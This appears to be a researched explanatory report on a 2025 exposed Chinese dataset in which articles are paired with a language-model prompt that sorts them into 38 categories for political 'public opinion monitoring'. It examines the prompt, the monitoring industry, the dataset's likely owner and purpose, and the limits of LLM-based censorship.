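# The Chinese dataset for flagging politically sensitive content with a language model, exposed in 2025

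## How the database was found, and the monitoring industry behind it

In March 2025 a researcher writing under the name NetAskari described a database on a Baidu server that anyone with an internet connection could read. Baidu runs one of China's largest search engines and is a major developer of AI. The database held about 300 gigabytes of data, including a large collection of Chinese articles. Each article came with the same prompt, a written instruction for a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. The prompt instructed the model to sort the article into a category for use in "public opinion monitoring" (*yuqing jiance*), which means tracking and analysing online discussion for governments and companies so that they can respond to it or control it.

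NetAskari published first, in a newsletter post called "Prompts in the open: China rules for LLMs". The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, followed on 24 March and credited NetAskari with the discovery. The technology news site TechCrunch ran its article on 26 March.

Those who studied the dataset examined different amounts of it. The China Media Project analysed "just a small portion" of the data. Its researcher read sample articles and tested the prompt by pasting it, along with a news article, into Chinese chatbots such as Baidu's Ernie Bot. TechCrunch consulted outside experts. According to vpnMentor's summary of the TechCrunch article, Xiao Qiang, who researches technology and human rights at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the dataset. TechNadu's summary, *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online*, includes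 comments on the dataset's wording from Michael Caster of the rights organisation Article 19.

The three publications all describe the same discovery. The later accounts rely on NetAskari for the database's location, and ForkLog, which also summarised TechCrunch, gives the same finder and the same Baidu server. Being stored on a Baidu server does not by itself mean that Baidu created the database. More people have seen the contents, and their accounts of the dates are consistent. The China Media Project found articles published roughly between February and December 2024, and ForkLog also dates the latest entries to December 2024, so someone was still adding to the database about three months before the public heard of it.

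The size of the exposed dataset is less certain. The usual count is about 133,000 records, but 300 gigabytes would then average more than 2 megabytes per record, hundreds of times the size of a typical news article in plain text. Either the count covers only part of what was on the server, or the records contain much more than articles and prompts.

NetAskari has since made similar finds. *Sharp Eyes* (NetAskari, 2026) described an exposed dashboard built for the police in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing. It was a test system, but it held real passport numbers and phone numbers of foreign journalists. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026), published by Deutsche Welle, reported that NetAskari's own details were among them.

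### How a database ends up open

The database ran on Elasticsearch, widely used software for storing and searching large collections of records. Other programs connect to it over a network and can request a list of the collections on the server or the records themselves. Whether the server requires a password depends on how its operator set it up. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes an Elasticsearch server as unsecured when it lacks passwords, other authentication or limits on who can connect over the network.

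For most of Elasticsearch's history, operators had to switch on passwords, access rules and encryption themselves. Since version 8.0, the software has set them up when it first starts. *NoSQL security* (2022), a study of how much an outsider could get from databases reachable over the internet, listed Elasticsearch among the systems that did not have authentication on by default. Elastic, the company that makes the software, warns that running it without security leaves it open to "anyone who can send network traffic" to it. Anyone on the internet could therefore read an older installation that nobody had secured, or a newer one whose operator had turned the protection off, if it had a public address.

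Competent teams also leave databases unsecured, and Elastic's *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021) explains how. Someone builds a trial version on a local network with sample data and sees no reason to secure it yet. The project attracts interest and money, and by the time it goes live, nobody is thinking about security. NetAskari's *Tracking China's mass surveillance capabilities via abandoned online dashboards* describes often finding mock-ups, college assignments and prototypes that Chinese students and developers had put online without a login and forgotten. These habits make it plausible that the dataset was exposed by accident, but they also mean that an exposed system may be a prototype that was never put to real use.

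Open databases are common enough that the find needs no special explanation. Nolan's (2025) *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users' chat histories* reports that a cloud-security firm found exposed data from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in January 2025, two months before NetAskari's discovery became public. BeyondMachines' *Massive Elasticsearch Exposure Leaks 8.7 Billion Records* describes an Elasticsearch system that researchers found on 1 January 2026. It held billions of records with names, national ID numbers and addresses, mostly of Chinese citizens, and had been open for at least three weeks.

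The operator left the database unsecured, and NetAskari found it. Many reports, including the China Media Project's, call the dataset "leaked", but the word is imprecise because nobody broke in and no insider chose to hand the data over. By contrast, in February 2024 someone put online documents from a private security contractor linked to China's top policing agency. *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike* (Bajak and Kang, 2024) described that incident as an unauthorised dump, and Chinese police opened an investigation.

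The distinction affects how far one can trust the material. Nobody selected these records for an audience, as a leaker with a grudge or a cause might have, but nobody vouches for them either. A finder has to work out from the records who made them, and whether they are training data (examples used to adjust a model) or material that a finished model was supposed to process. Strangers may also have tampered with the records, since a database that requires no password often lets anyone write to it as well as read it. A hoax on this scale seems unlikely, though, because the forger would have had to gather hundreds of gigabytes, including ten months' worth of articles, some of which have since disappeared from the Chinese internet, and then leave it all on a server hoping someone would find it.

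### Public opinion monitoring

"Public opinion" is only an approximate translation of *yuqing*. In *Message Control*, a study by the online magazine ChinaFile, the literary scholar Perry Link explains that the word means roughly what the masses, "the people we rule", are expressing, especially about matters that touch on that rule. The word implies an official who is listening and may have to act. *Message Control* is the most detailed public study of the monitoring industry. It draws on about 3,100 procurement notices that Chinese central and local authorities issued between January 2007 and August 2020.

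The Communist Party has monitored public opinion since it took power, but the commercial monitoring industry grew out of a scandal in 2007. Parents searching the countryside for missing children exposed a brick kiln complex in Shanxi province that held more than 400 migrant workers, including children, in slave-like conditions. The news spread online that June faster than the authorities could contain it. According to the China Media Project, this changed how the leadership thought about the internet, and by 2008 an "online public opinion monitoring" industry had formed. State media such as the People's Daily and the Xinhua news agency, universities and private technology firms all set up monitoring operations. Their analysts collected what people wrote online and looked for stories that might threaten their clients. GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences,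 was selling a monitoring system by 2009. Its advertising used the 2008 contaminated milk scandal as an example of a crisis clients would want to catch (Ohlberg 2026, *Outsourcing Influence*).

By 2013, monitoring-related revenue at People's Daily Online was about to pass 100 million yuan, then around 16 million dollars, according to the newspaper Southern Weekly, which the China Media Project cites. Southern Weekly also reported that local governments made up 57 percent of monitoring clients. The rest included companies looking after their brands. Some of the work resembles what brand-management firms do anywhere, but ChinaFile points out that in China the client may have the power to bury or remove what the monitoring turns up.

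A central directive then made monitoring, a service many offices already bought, close to an obligation. On 30 July 2016 the State Council General Office (2016), which serves China's cabinet, ordered governments at every level to set up mechanisms for monitoring, assessing and responding to public opinion about their work. They had to hold a press conference within 24 hours for the most serious emergencies and respond to other matters within 48 hours. Performance would count in officials' assessments, and those who did nothing could expect public criticism and a summons to explain themselves. The State Council's English summary, *Chinese government calls for effective response to public* (2016), presents the directive as a step towards more open government, and much of the directive does read that way, since it tells officials to stick to facts and address what people are asking. But to meet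 the deadlines, offices also had to spot public concerns quickly. Ohlberg says the directive boosted demand for monitoring services, as courts, hospitals, universities and tax bureaus joined propaganda departments and police in routinely buying them.

Officials also had their own reasons to buy, since complaints from citizens can damage a career and it helps to deal with local trouble before Beijing hears of it. In a 2017 notice quoted by ChinaFile, the propaganda department of Jiayuguan, a small city in Gansu province, said that negative opinion about the city was "increasing by the day" and that its staff could not keep up with the number of websites. The department wanted software and a service team to catch problems early.

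Other notices in the ChinaFile study give a fair idea of what such a purchase involved before LLMs. The high court of Tibet wanted a system covering at least 30,000 websites and 3,000 forums. A buyer identified only as "a certain work unit" listed five triggers for an early warning:

- a large number of reposts
- sensitive words from a preset list
- a post by an influential account
- activity on a website with a history of incidents
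- the anniversary of a sensitive event

The second of these, keyword filtering, blocks or flags a text because it contains a listed word or phrase. None of the five requires software to understand what an article is about; people did that work. In 2019 the Beijing traffic police asked for three or more analysts, on duty around the clock, to categorise incoming information, screen it and check it by hand. The police expected 10 to 15 bulletins on sensitive matters every day. Attaching a category to each item is called data labelling, and the prompt in the exposed dataset instructs a model to do it.

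Lists of categories were not new either. In 2017 the propaganda department of Fuzhou, a coastal city facing Taiwan, listed the subjects it wanted monitored. They included accidents and natural disasters, demonstrations and petitioning, attacks on the Party committee or government departments, and any news or city ranking that might hurt Fuzhou's reputation. A contractor's staff use such a list to decide what to flag, roughly as an LLM uses the categories in the prompt.

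What happens after a post is flagged depends on the client, since only some bodies can have a post deleted. The 2016 directive tells departments that find seriously harmful rumours to pass them to the police and internet regulators. The ChinaFile study describes how this worked for the State Administration of Taxation, whose contractor had to collect links to damaging posts so that the tax authority could ask the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission for help in removing them. (The commission's office is better known as the Cyberspace Administration of China, or CAC, the national internet regulator.) Other buyers wanted daily reports, advice on what to say in a crisis, or paid commenters who would crowd out a complaint with friendlier posts. An article that a model flags for public opinion monitoring could therefore lead to any of these responses, including deletion.

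Ohlberg describes the market as fragmented and competitive, with many vendors offering similar products and government offices switching between them. ChinaFile counted about 40 Party and state offices in Beijing alone that had each sought their own system. The sellers include listed companies such as Beijing TRS Information Technology, firms tied to research institutes such as GoLaxy, and offshoots of the People's Daily, Xinhua and other official media. Some now build LLMs such as DeepSeek's R1 directly into their products, while others use them as a base for their own models. GoLaxy is among the vendors claiming that DeepSeek's technology has made their own monitoring more effective. By the time NetAskari's find became public, a great many Chinese companies therefore had a commercial reason to write a prompt for sorting articles by political sensitivity.

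## What the records tell the model to do

Every article comes with the same prompt, so a single record shows how the sorting works. The exposed prompt has all four parts that *ChatGPT 提示词* ("ChatGPT prompts"), a textbook chapter from Tsinghua University Press, lists for a prompt: an instruction, background, the material to work on and a description of the output.

### One record, step by step

The background gives the model the role of "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management", in the China Media Project's translation. An annotator labels data, and the purpose here is to monitor public opinion. People who write prompts often assign a role like this because it steers the model towards the kind of answer a person in that job would give. The job is not unusual either. In the textbook's sample prompt, a data annotator marking place names wants the model to extract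 them from a story about two friends travelling around China.

The records contain an article, an instruction to analyse the whole article and determine which of 38 categories it belongs to, and a description of each category.

The records tell the model to return the category in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text format in which every piece of information has a name next to it. An answer might be `{"category": "sports"}`, though the field name here is made up. Without a set format, a chatbot would more likely reply that the article seems to be mainly about sports but also touches on local politics. A person can easily read that, but a program may misread it. With JSON, the program can look up "category", find one value and store it, count it or use it to decide where to send the article. This matters with 133,000 articles because nobody will read the replies one at a time. In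 the China Media Project's test, Ernie Bot returned one of the listed categories in this form.

Sorting news like this is a routine use of LLMs. DeepSeek's *内容分类* ("content classification") is a sample prompt for software developers that tells the model to act as an expert in classifying news. The model must answer with only the name of one of ten categories, such as politics, technology and sports. The sample article is about SpaceX resuming rocket launches after American regulators briefly halted them, and the sample answer is "technology".

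The exposed prompt does the same job with almost four times as many categories. It differs in its stated purpose, public opinion monitoring, and in the "highest priority" its author gave to three categories. Without those, it could be mistaken for the part of a news app that assigns articles to pages.

### The three priority categories

The three categories are military affairs, social developments (*shehui dongtai*) and current affairs (*shizheng dongtai*). The China Media Project and ForkLog's *Data Leak Reveals Extent of Censorship in China* (2025) describe what they cover in the most detail. ForkLog retells TechCrunch's findings and does not assign its subjects to categories, so the table places them where they seem to fit.

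| Category | Wording quoted by the China Media Project | Subjects listed by ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Military affairs | "information related to the military field" | Troop movements, exercises and weapons |
| Social developments | "social problems, livelihood contradictions, emergencies" | Pollution and food safety scandals, financial fraud, labour disputes that could lead to protests |
| Current affairs | "Taiwan's political situation" | Taiwan policy, political satire |

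"Livelihood contradictions" is the Party's term for conflicts over things like wages, housing and medical care. Many of the social subjects, like the Shanxi brick kiln scandal, can anger many people at once, often at a local official or a company that officials were supposed to supervise. Culture and sports, at the other end of the list, are not priority subjects. According to ForkLog, content in the priority areas should be flagged immediately, while a review of a museum exhibition is only labeled.

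The China Media Project calls Taiwan the only explicit example in the 38 categories, but ForkLog gives a list of subjects. This may be because the China Media Project counted only specific cases, such as a particular place, and not types of event such as "labour disputes". It may also be because the dataset contains more than one version of the prompt. ForkLog describes a model that decides whether content relates to politics, social life or the military, which is a different task from choosing among 38 categories. Neither account mentions a second version, but the China Media Project looked at only a small part of the data and could have missed one. A second version would explain why ForkLog's list is so much more detailed.

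### What the articles are about

The articles range from state media announcements to sensational opinion pieces by "self-media", the Chinese term for social media accounts run by individuals or small outfits. ForkLog's examples include complaints about rural poverty, a report about a Communist Party member and bribery, and a text about corrupt police officers persecuting entrepreneurs. Another text is an anecdote about how power does not last.

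The China Media Project found several articles that belong under social developments:

- a story about a doctor who went to prison for fraudulent diagnoses
- advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge
- the case of a headhunter who illegally obtained the personal information of at least 12,000 people

Only the second of these looks like something a censor would obviously want to remove. The other two are crime stories in which the authorities caught or punished someone, and a newspaper anywhere might run them. They could interest a client of a monitoring service, such as a hospital or a health bureau that wants to know when people discuss crooked doctors.

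The military articles are just as mixed. One, which has since disappeared from the Chinese internet, suggested that a more militaristic North Korea with Russian backing had turned the region into a "powder keg". Another was a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers on their Himalayan border in October 2024. It was part of a state media campaign to improve relations between the two countries, so the government wanted people to read it. The prompt has no separate category for the official version of events.

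The China Media Project concludes that the exposed prompt sorts articles by subject alone, regardless of whether they are accurate or reliable. The published categories don't measure hostility to the government, and the prompt doesn't judge anyone's loyalties. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes a separate Chinese plan that comes closer to doing so. It involved collecting at least 50,000 news articles related to Taiwan and sorting the people in them into four groups, including "hardliner" and "friendly".

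Political satire is a partial exception, because its subject is hard to separate from its criticism. ForkLog reports that if someone uses a historical analogy to comment on "current political figures", the model should flag it immediately. An essay about a foolish emperor, for example, appears to be about history. To classify it as current affairs, the model has to infer that the author means someone alive, and such essays are usually critical.

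Sorting by subject suits the way China controls information, because on some subjects the authorities care about who is speaking as well as what they say. Chinese military journalists have long warned about self-media spreading "false and negative information" on military matters. An article about Taiwan that has since disappeared argued that the United States was reconsidering its use of the island "as a tool to try and suppress China". That argument is hardly an attack on Beijing, so dissent seems an unlikely reason for the article's disappearance. However, nothing connects the deletion to the label, and the author or the platform could have taken the article down for another reason.

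### An invented article

The following article is invented, but it resembles the kinds of stories in the dataset:

> Players at a county-owned professional football club refused to train on Monday and gathered outside the county government building to demand eight months of unpaid wages. The club's chairman, who is also a deputy head of the county, is under investigation for taking bribes from the company that built the stadium. About 200 supporters joined the players before police told everyone to leave.

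A model following the prompt could reasonably choose at least three categories. The article is about a football club, so it could go under sports. It is also about a wage dispute that has drawn a crowd to a government building, which closely fits social developments. And it reports a bribery investigation into a county official, which fits current affairs.

If "highest priority" means that a priority category wins whenever an article fits more than one, the model can't answer "sports" and has to choose between the other two. But the phrase could also mean that someone should look at these articles first after the sorting. In that case it doesn't help the model choose, and "sports" remains a defensible answer.

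Even without sports, no category clearly fits best. `{"category": "social developments"}` would be a good answer because most of the article is about the protest, but `{"category": "current affairs"}` would be about as good because the most powerful person in it is an official suspected of corruption. The same problem appears in the real data, where the China Media Project found articles about officials sentenced for corruption under both categories. LLM output is also usually somewhat random, so the same model could give different answers to the same borderline article on different days.

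Mixing up two priority categories probably does a monitoring client little harm. The article still gets attention, although it may go to the wrong desk or distort a weekly count. Labelling an article about a protest outside a government building as sports would be more serious, because it would then fall outside the priority categories. To avoid this, a client would have to let a good deal of harmless material into those categories.

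If the county's press office then publishes its own version, in which the government has settled the wages and the grateful players are back in training, the label should be the same because the subject has hardly changed. It should also be the same if a blogger made up the whole protest. The label can flag all three articles, but a person or another program still has to work out which one is propaganda, which is false and whether the county needs to do anything.

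### Checking the headline numbers

The records are better described as articles waiting for a label, and the China Media Project describes them in much the same way. TechNadu calls them "133,000 flagged examples", which makes it sound as if someone had already judged all of them to be sensitive. But the prompt includes categories for culture and sports, which suggests that the collection also contains articles that aren't sensitive. Some records may already have had answers stored with them, since the China Media Project does not explain where the labels on the corruption stories came from.

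It is unclear how many of the 133,000 articles belong in the three priority categories. An even spread across all 38 categories would put about 8 percent there, or roughly 10,500, but news is not spread evenly, and whoever collected the articles may have preferred political ones. The published examples don't show the actual share, because journalists and researchers naturally pick out sensitive articles over routine ones such as basketball results.

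ForkLog reports that the Chinese word for Taiwan occurs more than 15,000 times in the dataset. Even if no article used it more than once, only about 11 percent of the records would contain it. The real share is probably much lower, since an article about Taiwan tends to repeat the name. If each article mentioned it five times, the word would appear in 3,000 articles, or a little over 2 percent of the records.

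This count is also odd because the prompts alone should produce at least 133,000 mentions of Taiwan, one for each record. The version of the prompt that the China Media Project describes contains the word "Taiwan", and the prompt comes with every article. Either the count left out the prompts, or it covered only some of the records, or many records have a prompt that doesn't name Taiwan. The last possibility would fit the idea that there is more than one version of the prompt. The 11 percent ceiling holds only if the count covered all the records.

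The average record size, about 2.3 megabytes, is the hardest number to explain. A Chinese character takes up three bytes in the most common text encoding, so a record of that size could hold about 750,000 characters, more than most novels. A generous estimate for a record with a 2,000-character article and a 3,000-character prompt is 15 kilobytes. At that size, all 133,000 records would total about 2 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of the dataset's actual size.

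The indexes that make a database searchable, and any spare copies of its records, might make it a few times larger, but it would have to grow 150-fold to reach 300 gigabytes. Images stored with the articles could take up much of the space, or the server could have held other datasets.

Published accounts differ on how the 133,000 records relate to the 300 gigabytes of data. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* applies both figures to the same material, a 300-gigabyte dataset containing 133,000 pieces of content and prompts. TechNadu says the examples came "from" the 300 gigabytes, which could include much more material. The China Media Project mentions hundreds of gigabytes but doesn't give a number of records.

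The discrepancy remains unexplained, and it affects estimates of the operation's size. If all 300 gigabytes consisted of records of about 15 kilobytes, there would be some 20 million records, which would suggest a service processing a large share of China's online news. If the rest was images or unrelated files, 133,000 articles over about ten months comes to fewer than 450 a day, a modest number for a commercial monitoring company.

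## Who built the dataset, and for what

ForkLog reports that nobody knows for certain who created the records, and the China Media Project writes that the dataset's exact purpose "remains unclear". These are separate questions, because a local propaganda office, Baidu and a company with twenty employees could all want the same articles sorted in the same way, and each could have several reasons for wanting it. There is more evidence about the purpose than about the owner.

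### Labelling by an existing model

The simplest explanation is that someone was sending the articles to an LLM that had already been trained and collecting the categories it returned. According to the China Media Project, the prompt works this way in Ernie Bot and DeepSeek without special training.

Two strings in the records, "eb35" and "eb_speedpro", fit this explanation because they look like short names for models in ERNIE, Baidu's family of LLMs. One programming toolkit, documented in Baidu's *ERNIE Bot*, has developers enter their credentials in settings that begin with "EB_" and lets them choose a model called "ernie-3.5". Another, documented in Baidu's *qianfan package*, includes a model called "EBPlugin". "EB" therefore almost certainly stands for ERNIE Bot, and "eb35" for ERNIE 3.5. The other string matches ERNIE Speed Pro, which LLM Reference's *ERNIE Speed Pro* describes as a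 lightweight Baidu model for handling large volumes of text at very low cost.

A screenshot caption in TechNadu also mentions "prompt tokens". Tokens are the pieces an LLM divides text into, and companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token. The reply from such a model often comes with a count of the tokens in the prompt. If the records contain these counts, someone had probably already run the articles through a model. But developers also count tokens in advance to estimate a bill, so the phrase alone doesn't prove that anyone did.

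Running the records through a language model would have cost little. LLM Reference lists a price of $0.044 per million input tokens for ERNIE Speed Pro. At about 5,000 characters per record and one token per character, all 133,000 records come to 665 million tokens, which would cost about $29 to process. The answers would add less than a dollar because each is only a few words long. Even 20 million records, roughly the number that would fill 300 gigabytes, would cost about $4,400. Prices in 2024 may have been different and ERNIE 3.5 may cost more, but almost any company or government office could have afforded the job.

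The China Media Project describes articles that still "require labeling", but a finished job should have left a category next to each one. The records may have been waiting to be labeled, or the program may have saved its answers elsewhere. A record containing an article, a category and the name of the model that chose it would settle the matter. It would also help to know whether both ERNIE models received the same articles. If they did, someone may have been comparing them before choosing one, and the whole dataset could be left over from a trial.

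### Training data for a new model

Some reports describe the dataset as training data. Parvez (2025), in *Leaked AI Dataset Reveals China’s Censorship Ambitions*, writes that Chinese entities "are training" LLMs to automate political censorship. The prompt does tell the model to act as a data annotator, and developers often label data to train a model on it.

Training a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, normally requires examples labeled with the correct category. The model predicts a category for each example, and training adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to the labels. A model can't learn the 38 categories this way from unlabeled articles, so the records as the China Media Project describes them are not yet training data for a classifier.

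The articles could have become training data later. A developer could have a large model label them, ask people to check some of the labels, and then train a smaller model on the labelled articles. The smaller model might do the same job faster and without the long prompt. The China Media Project cites a report by China's state broadcaster that machines now do about 60 percent of data labelling. The project also points out that DeepSeek developed its R1 model partly by feeding prompts to an earlier model and collecting the responses.

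The two ERNIE names would fit this arrangement if ERNIE 3.5 supplied the labels and ERNIE Speed Pro learned from them. LobeChat's *ERNIE Speed 128K*, a catalogue entry for a related model, recommends that model as a base for fine-tuning, or further training for a particular job. But an off-the-shelf model could sort the whole collection for about $29, so better accuracy would be a stronger reason to train a new one than the little money it would save.

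The clearest evidence of training would be labels that people had corrected, or a split of the articles into training and test sets. The name of a customised model would also suggest training.

### The log of a monitoring service

The ultimate goal stated in the prompt is to filter information for "public opinion monitoring services", so the records could be the log of a service that already had customers. Such a service would collect a mixture of state media and self-media articles, and the ten months of publication dates could reflect ten months of work.

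Publication dates only show when the articles appeared. Someone could have downloaded the entire collection in a week in December 2024. Records of when each article was labelled would be more informative, because a service that promises early warnings has to classify a story within minutes or hours. If the dataset came from such a service, the gaps between publication and labelling would be short day after day.

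A running service would also have kept adding articles until NetAskari found the database. The latest known entries are from December 2024, about three months before NetAskari published. If NetAskari first opened the database shortly before publishing, nobody had added anything for two months or more, which would suggest an abandoned trial or an old copy. If NetAskari found it in December or early January, the end date is little help in telling whether the service was still running.

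The accounts of the prompt don't mention a client either. Some subjects on Fuzhou's list were about Fuzhou itself, but the exposed prompt's categories are general enough to suit many customers. A vendor could sort all incoming news once and then search the results for each client's name, which would explain why the categories include culture and sports. Finding client names, alerts or finished reports on the same server would make it much more likely that the dataset was part of a working service.

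### Material for censoring chatbots

Global Voices discusses the dataset alongside the training of Chinese LLMs to censor their own answers, but says the dataset's main purpose "seems to be classifying content related to public opinion". ForkLog reports that TechCrunch mentioned improving the censorship of Chinese AI models as another possible use.

Chinese chatbot developers have a reason to sort text by political sensitivity. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes the approval process that followed China's July 2023 rules for generative AI. According to Global Voices, developers are not allowed to train on material the authorities have censored or consider illegal. A developer could use the 38 categories to find articles that need checking before training a chatbot on them.

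This explanation has the least support of the four. The categories would be a poor filter for a chatbot's training data because they sort by subject. A developer who removed everything under current affairs would lose the official position on Taiwan, which a Chinese chatbot needs to learn, along with criticism of it. The articles would also be of little use for teaching a chatbot when to refuse. For that, a developer would want users' questions paired with approved answers or refusals, and none of the published descriptions of the dataset mention such pairs. The prompt's stated purpose has nothing to do with chatbots.

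The evidence best fits a labelling job. Too few records have been published to tell whether the job was a trial, a step in training a smaller model, or part of a working service.

### Baidu

The database was on a Baidu server and the model names appear to be Baidu's, which makes Baidu an obvious suspect, but both would also be true if a Baidu customer had built the dataset. Baidu rents out servers, and anyone who looks up a rented server's internet address will still see Baidu's name. Baidu also sells access to its models, and its Qianfan toolkit lets any customer with an access key send a list of prompts in one batch and choose how many to process at a time, which is convenient for labeling thousands of articles.

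The China Media Project is inconsistent about whether the dataset came from Baidu. It says that Baidu "could not be confirmed as the source of this dataset", but later refers to "Baidu's dataset" and says the records strongly suggest "Baidu is using AI" to automate the work of human reviewers. Its evidence for the stronger claim is the server and the fact that the prompt works in Ernie Bot, but the prompt also works in DeepSeek. It then asks whether Baidu developed the categories or state regulators imposed them. A monitoring company could also have written them, and the same article describes an industry of such companies.

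Baidu could still have built the dataset. It sells content moderation tools, so it could have been developing a product for monitoring clients, and it might also have wanted the labels for its own platforms. The China Media Project notes that Chinese platforms employ thousands of people, sometimes tens of thousands, to meet the government's monitoring demands at the companies' own expense. An LLM that sorted articles for a few dollars would appeal to any of them. Evidence that Baidu built the dataset would have to be something an outside customer wouldn't have, such as employee accounts or the names of internal systems.

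### A state body

Xiao Qiang, the Berkeley researcher who examined the dataset, believes the state is behind it. In Parvez's summary, Xiao considers the dataset "clear evidence" that the Chinese government or its affiliates want to use LLMs to make repression more effective. This is a claim about what the government wants, and it could be true even if no official ever saw the prompt. Read loosely, "affiliates" could also include the monitoring arms of the People's Daily and Xinhua, or a private contractor.

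If a company built the system in the hope of finding buyers, the dataset would mainly show what that company expected the government to want. This would still be useful evidence, since vendors know their customers, but weaker than a government order.

According to TechNadu, Michael Caster of Article 19 noted that the dataset refers to "public opinion work", a term people often connect with the CAC, China's internet regulator. ForkLog reports that he considers the wording a strong hint that the system serves the government's goals, because the CAC oversees this area and the term usually refers to censorship and propaganda.

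The strength of the hint depends on the original Chinese wording. "Public opinion work" is the usual English translation of *yulun gongzuo*, an established Party term for managing the media and propaganda. The China Media Project gives the Chinese name for monitoring and management services as *yuqing yewu*. *Yewu* can mean an office's work or a company's line of business. If the records use *yuqing yewu*, a translator could reasonably write either "public opinion work" or "public opinion services", though only the first sounds like a Party document. Vendors sell *yuqing* monitoring to hospitals, courts and consumer brands, so *yuqing yewu* would suggest the industry in general rather than the CAC.

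The three priority categories are better evidence of a government purpose. The China Media Project argues that they match state interests rather than commercial ones, and a car manufacturer would have little apparent reason to prioritize military news. But the categories don't suit every government client. A small city's press office worries about local protests and has little reason to follow Taiwanese politics. A central agency would care about both, as would a platform that could be punished for the articles it carries. The China Media Project found no CAC regulation that uses these three categories, although the regulator could have issued instructions privately.

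Official denials are unlikely to help establish who built the dataset or why. Washinmura's *OpenAI* (2026), a news item that draws on Reuters, quotes the Chinese embassy's response to OpenAI research on Chinese influence operations. The embassy was not familiar with the research but said that it "firmly opposes any groundless attacks or slander against China". A government can issue that kind of rejection without looking at the evidence, so it is weak evidence of whether a particular accusation is true.

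### A monitoring vendor

If a monitoring company that rented a server from Baidu built the dataset, that would explain most of what is known. Such a company would have a reason to write a prompt about public opinion monitoring services, and it could call ERNIE models as an ordinary customer. It would also want general categories that work for many clients, with the subjects that matter most to the government at the top, so that it could serve local governments and companies from the same collection of articles.

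Private companies do this kind of work for the state. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators posed as Americans on social media. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They used the accounts to spread messages, not to sort articles, so the case shows only that this kind of business relationship is plausible.

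A vendor therefore seems somewhat more likely than Baidu, and both seem more likely than a government office running the system itself. The published material contains no company name, contract or client that would confirm any of these possibilities.

### What better evidence looks like

Leaks from three Chinese companies contained much more information about their owners.

The first came from TopSec, a cybersecurity company founded in 1995. Security Affairs' *A data leak exposes the operations of the Chinese private firm TopSec* describes a document with more than 7,000 lines of employees' work logs and computer code, some of which connected to Chinese government systems. The leaked documents name the Ministry of Public Security as a client, with projects in Dandong and in the Shanghai districts of Songjiang and Pudong. One Shanghai project was called the "Cloud Monitoring Service Project".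 Security Affairs reports that the logs also name a censorship tool, Sparta. The Hacker News' *Data Leak Exposes TopSec's Role in China’s Censorship-as-a-Service Operations* (2025) mentions a state-owned enterprise among the prospective customers.

Even with all this, the security researchers who analysed the leak wrote only that TopSec was "likely" enabling censorship. They knew the files were TopSec's but had to work out what the company was doing. In the exposed dataset, the task is written out in every record, but the owner is not identified.

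Ohlberg uses leaked GoLaxy documents alongside company websites, media reports and government procurement records to trace the industry's links to the party-state, including military and intelligence units. A company's own papers may exaggerate its abilities or describe deals that never happened, but a procurement record can show that a government office sought such a service. Researchers could similarly search tenders and product brochures for the exposed prompt's 38 categories. A distinctive match would be a much better lead than the server's address.

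The third leak involved Geedge Networks, which builds technology for the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering and blocking internet traffic. The leak contained more than 500 gigabytes of internal documents and source code from Geedge and related institutions, according to the OECD's *Massive Leak Exposes AI-Powered Censorship and Surveillance Behind China's Great Firewall* (2025).

Some of the most useful evidence was in the files' metadata, the information a program saves about a file in addition to its contents. DomainTools' *A Deep Dive into China’s 500GB+ Censorship Data Breach* found usernames, organisations and editing histories in the Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Office programs often save these details automatically, and people forget to remove them, so an investigator can see who worked on an unsigned document and sometimes where they worked. Someone could fake the details,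 but it would be hard to do so consistently across thousands of files.

Elasticsearch records don't automatically include an author's name. The server may have held other clues, such as the names its operator gave to the collections, file paths, login accounts or the access key for the ERNIE models. Baidu could probably identify the owner without these clues, since it should have a customer account for anyone who rents its servers or pays to use its models.

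## What a language model adds to censorship, and where it falls short

Whoever built the dataset, the prompt only asks the model for a label, and a label removes nothing from the internet. For a post to disappear because of a monitoring service, roughly four things have to happen:

1. The service collects the text and sorts it by subject.
2. An analyst or another program decides that it matters to a particular client and sends an alert.
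3. The client decides what to do, which may be nothing.
4. A platform deletes the post, because the client or the internet regulator asked it to.

The exposed dataset documents only the first step. Nobody has published an alert, a client's reply or a deletion request from the server.

The second step also depends on information that a subject label lacks. Batke and Edelson, in *II. Service-Level Censorship*, cite a 2021 study of which users Chinese platforms report to the government. In that study, a user's influence and the number of reposts mattered more than the topic. A model that receives only an article's text can't determine how many people have read it.

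Platforms can censor more directly because they control the posts. Their software checks what users write and can remove it within seconds, without having to alert a client. But platforms also make money from lively discussion, and Batke and Edelson cite research on the social network Weibo showing that platforms sometimes ignore censorship orders to keep users engaged. A better classifier helps a company find the posts it is supposed to delete without making it more willing to delete them.

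### Keywords and allusions

Platforms have automated censorship mainly by filtering keywords. Some words block a post on their own, while others do so only in combination. A worker at a major Chinese search engine, quoted by Batke and Edelson, said that "concentration camp" becomes sensitive only when it appears with "Xinjiang". Users have tried to get around the filters by swapping in characters that sound the same. For a while they wrote *zhengfu*, "government", with a character that changed its meaning to "totally rotten". By 2021, Baidu and Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, were checking for such homophones.

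An allusion is harder to catch because it contains no disguised word to recover. The following post is invented:

> The man who winds our village clock was supposed to hand over the key after ten years. At the last meeting he explained that nobody else knows how to do it, and everyone clapped. It has been ten past four ever since. Lovely afternoon.

In 2018 China abolished the limit of two five-year terms for its president, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay in office beyond ten years. Many Chinese readers would get the joke, but a keyword filter for Xi's name or "term limit" would miss it. A censor who had seen the post could block any text containing both "clock" and "ten years", but that would also block advertisements for clocks with a ten-year guarantee, and the next writer could avoid the filter by replacing the clock with something else, such as a lighthouse.

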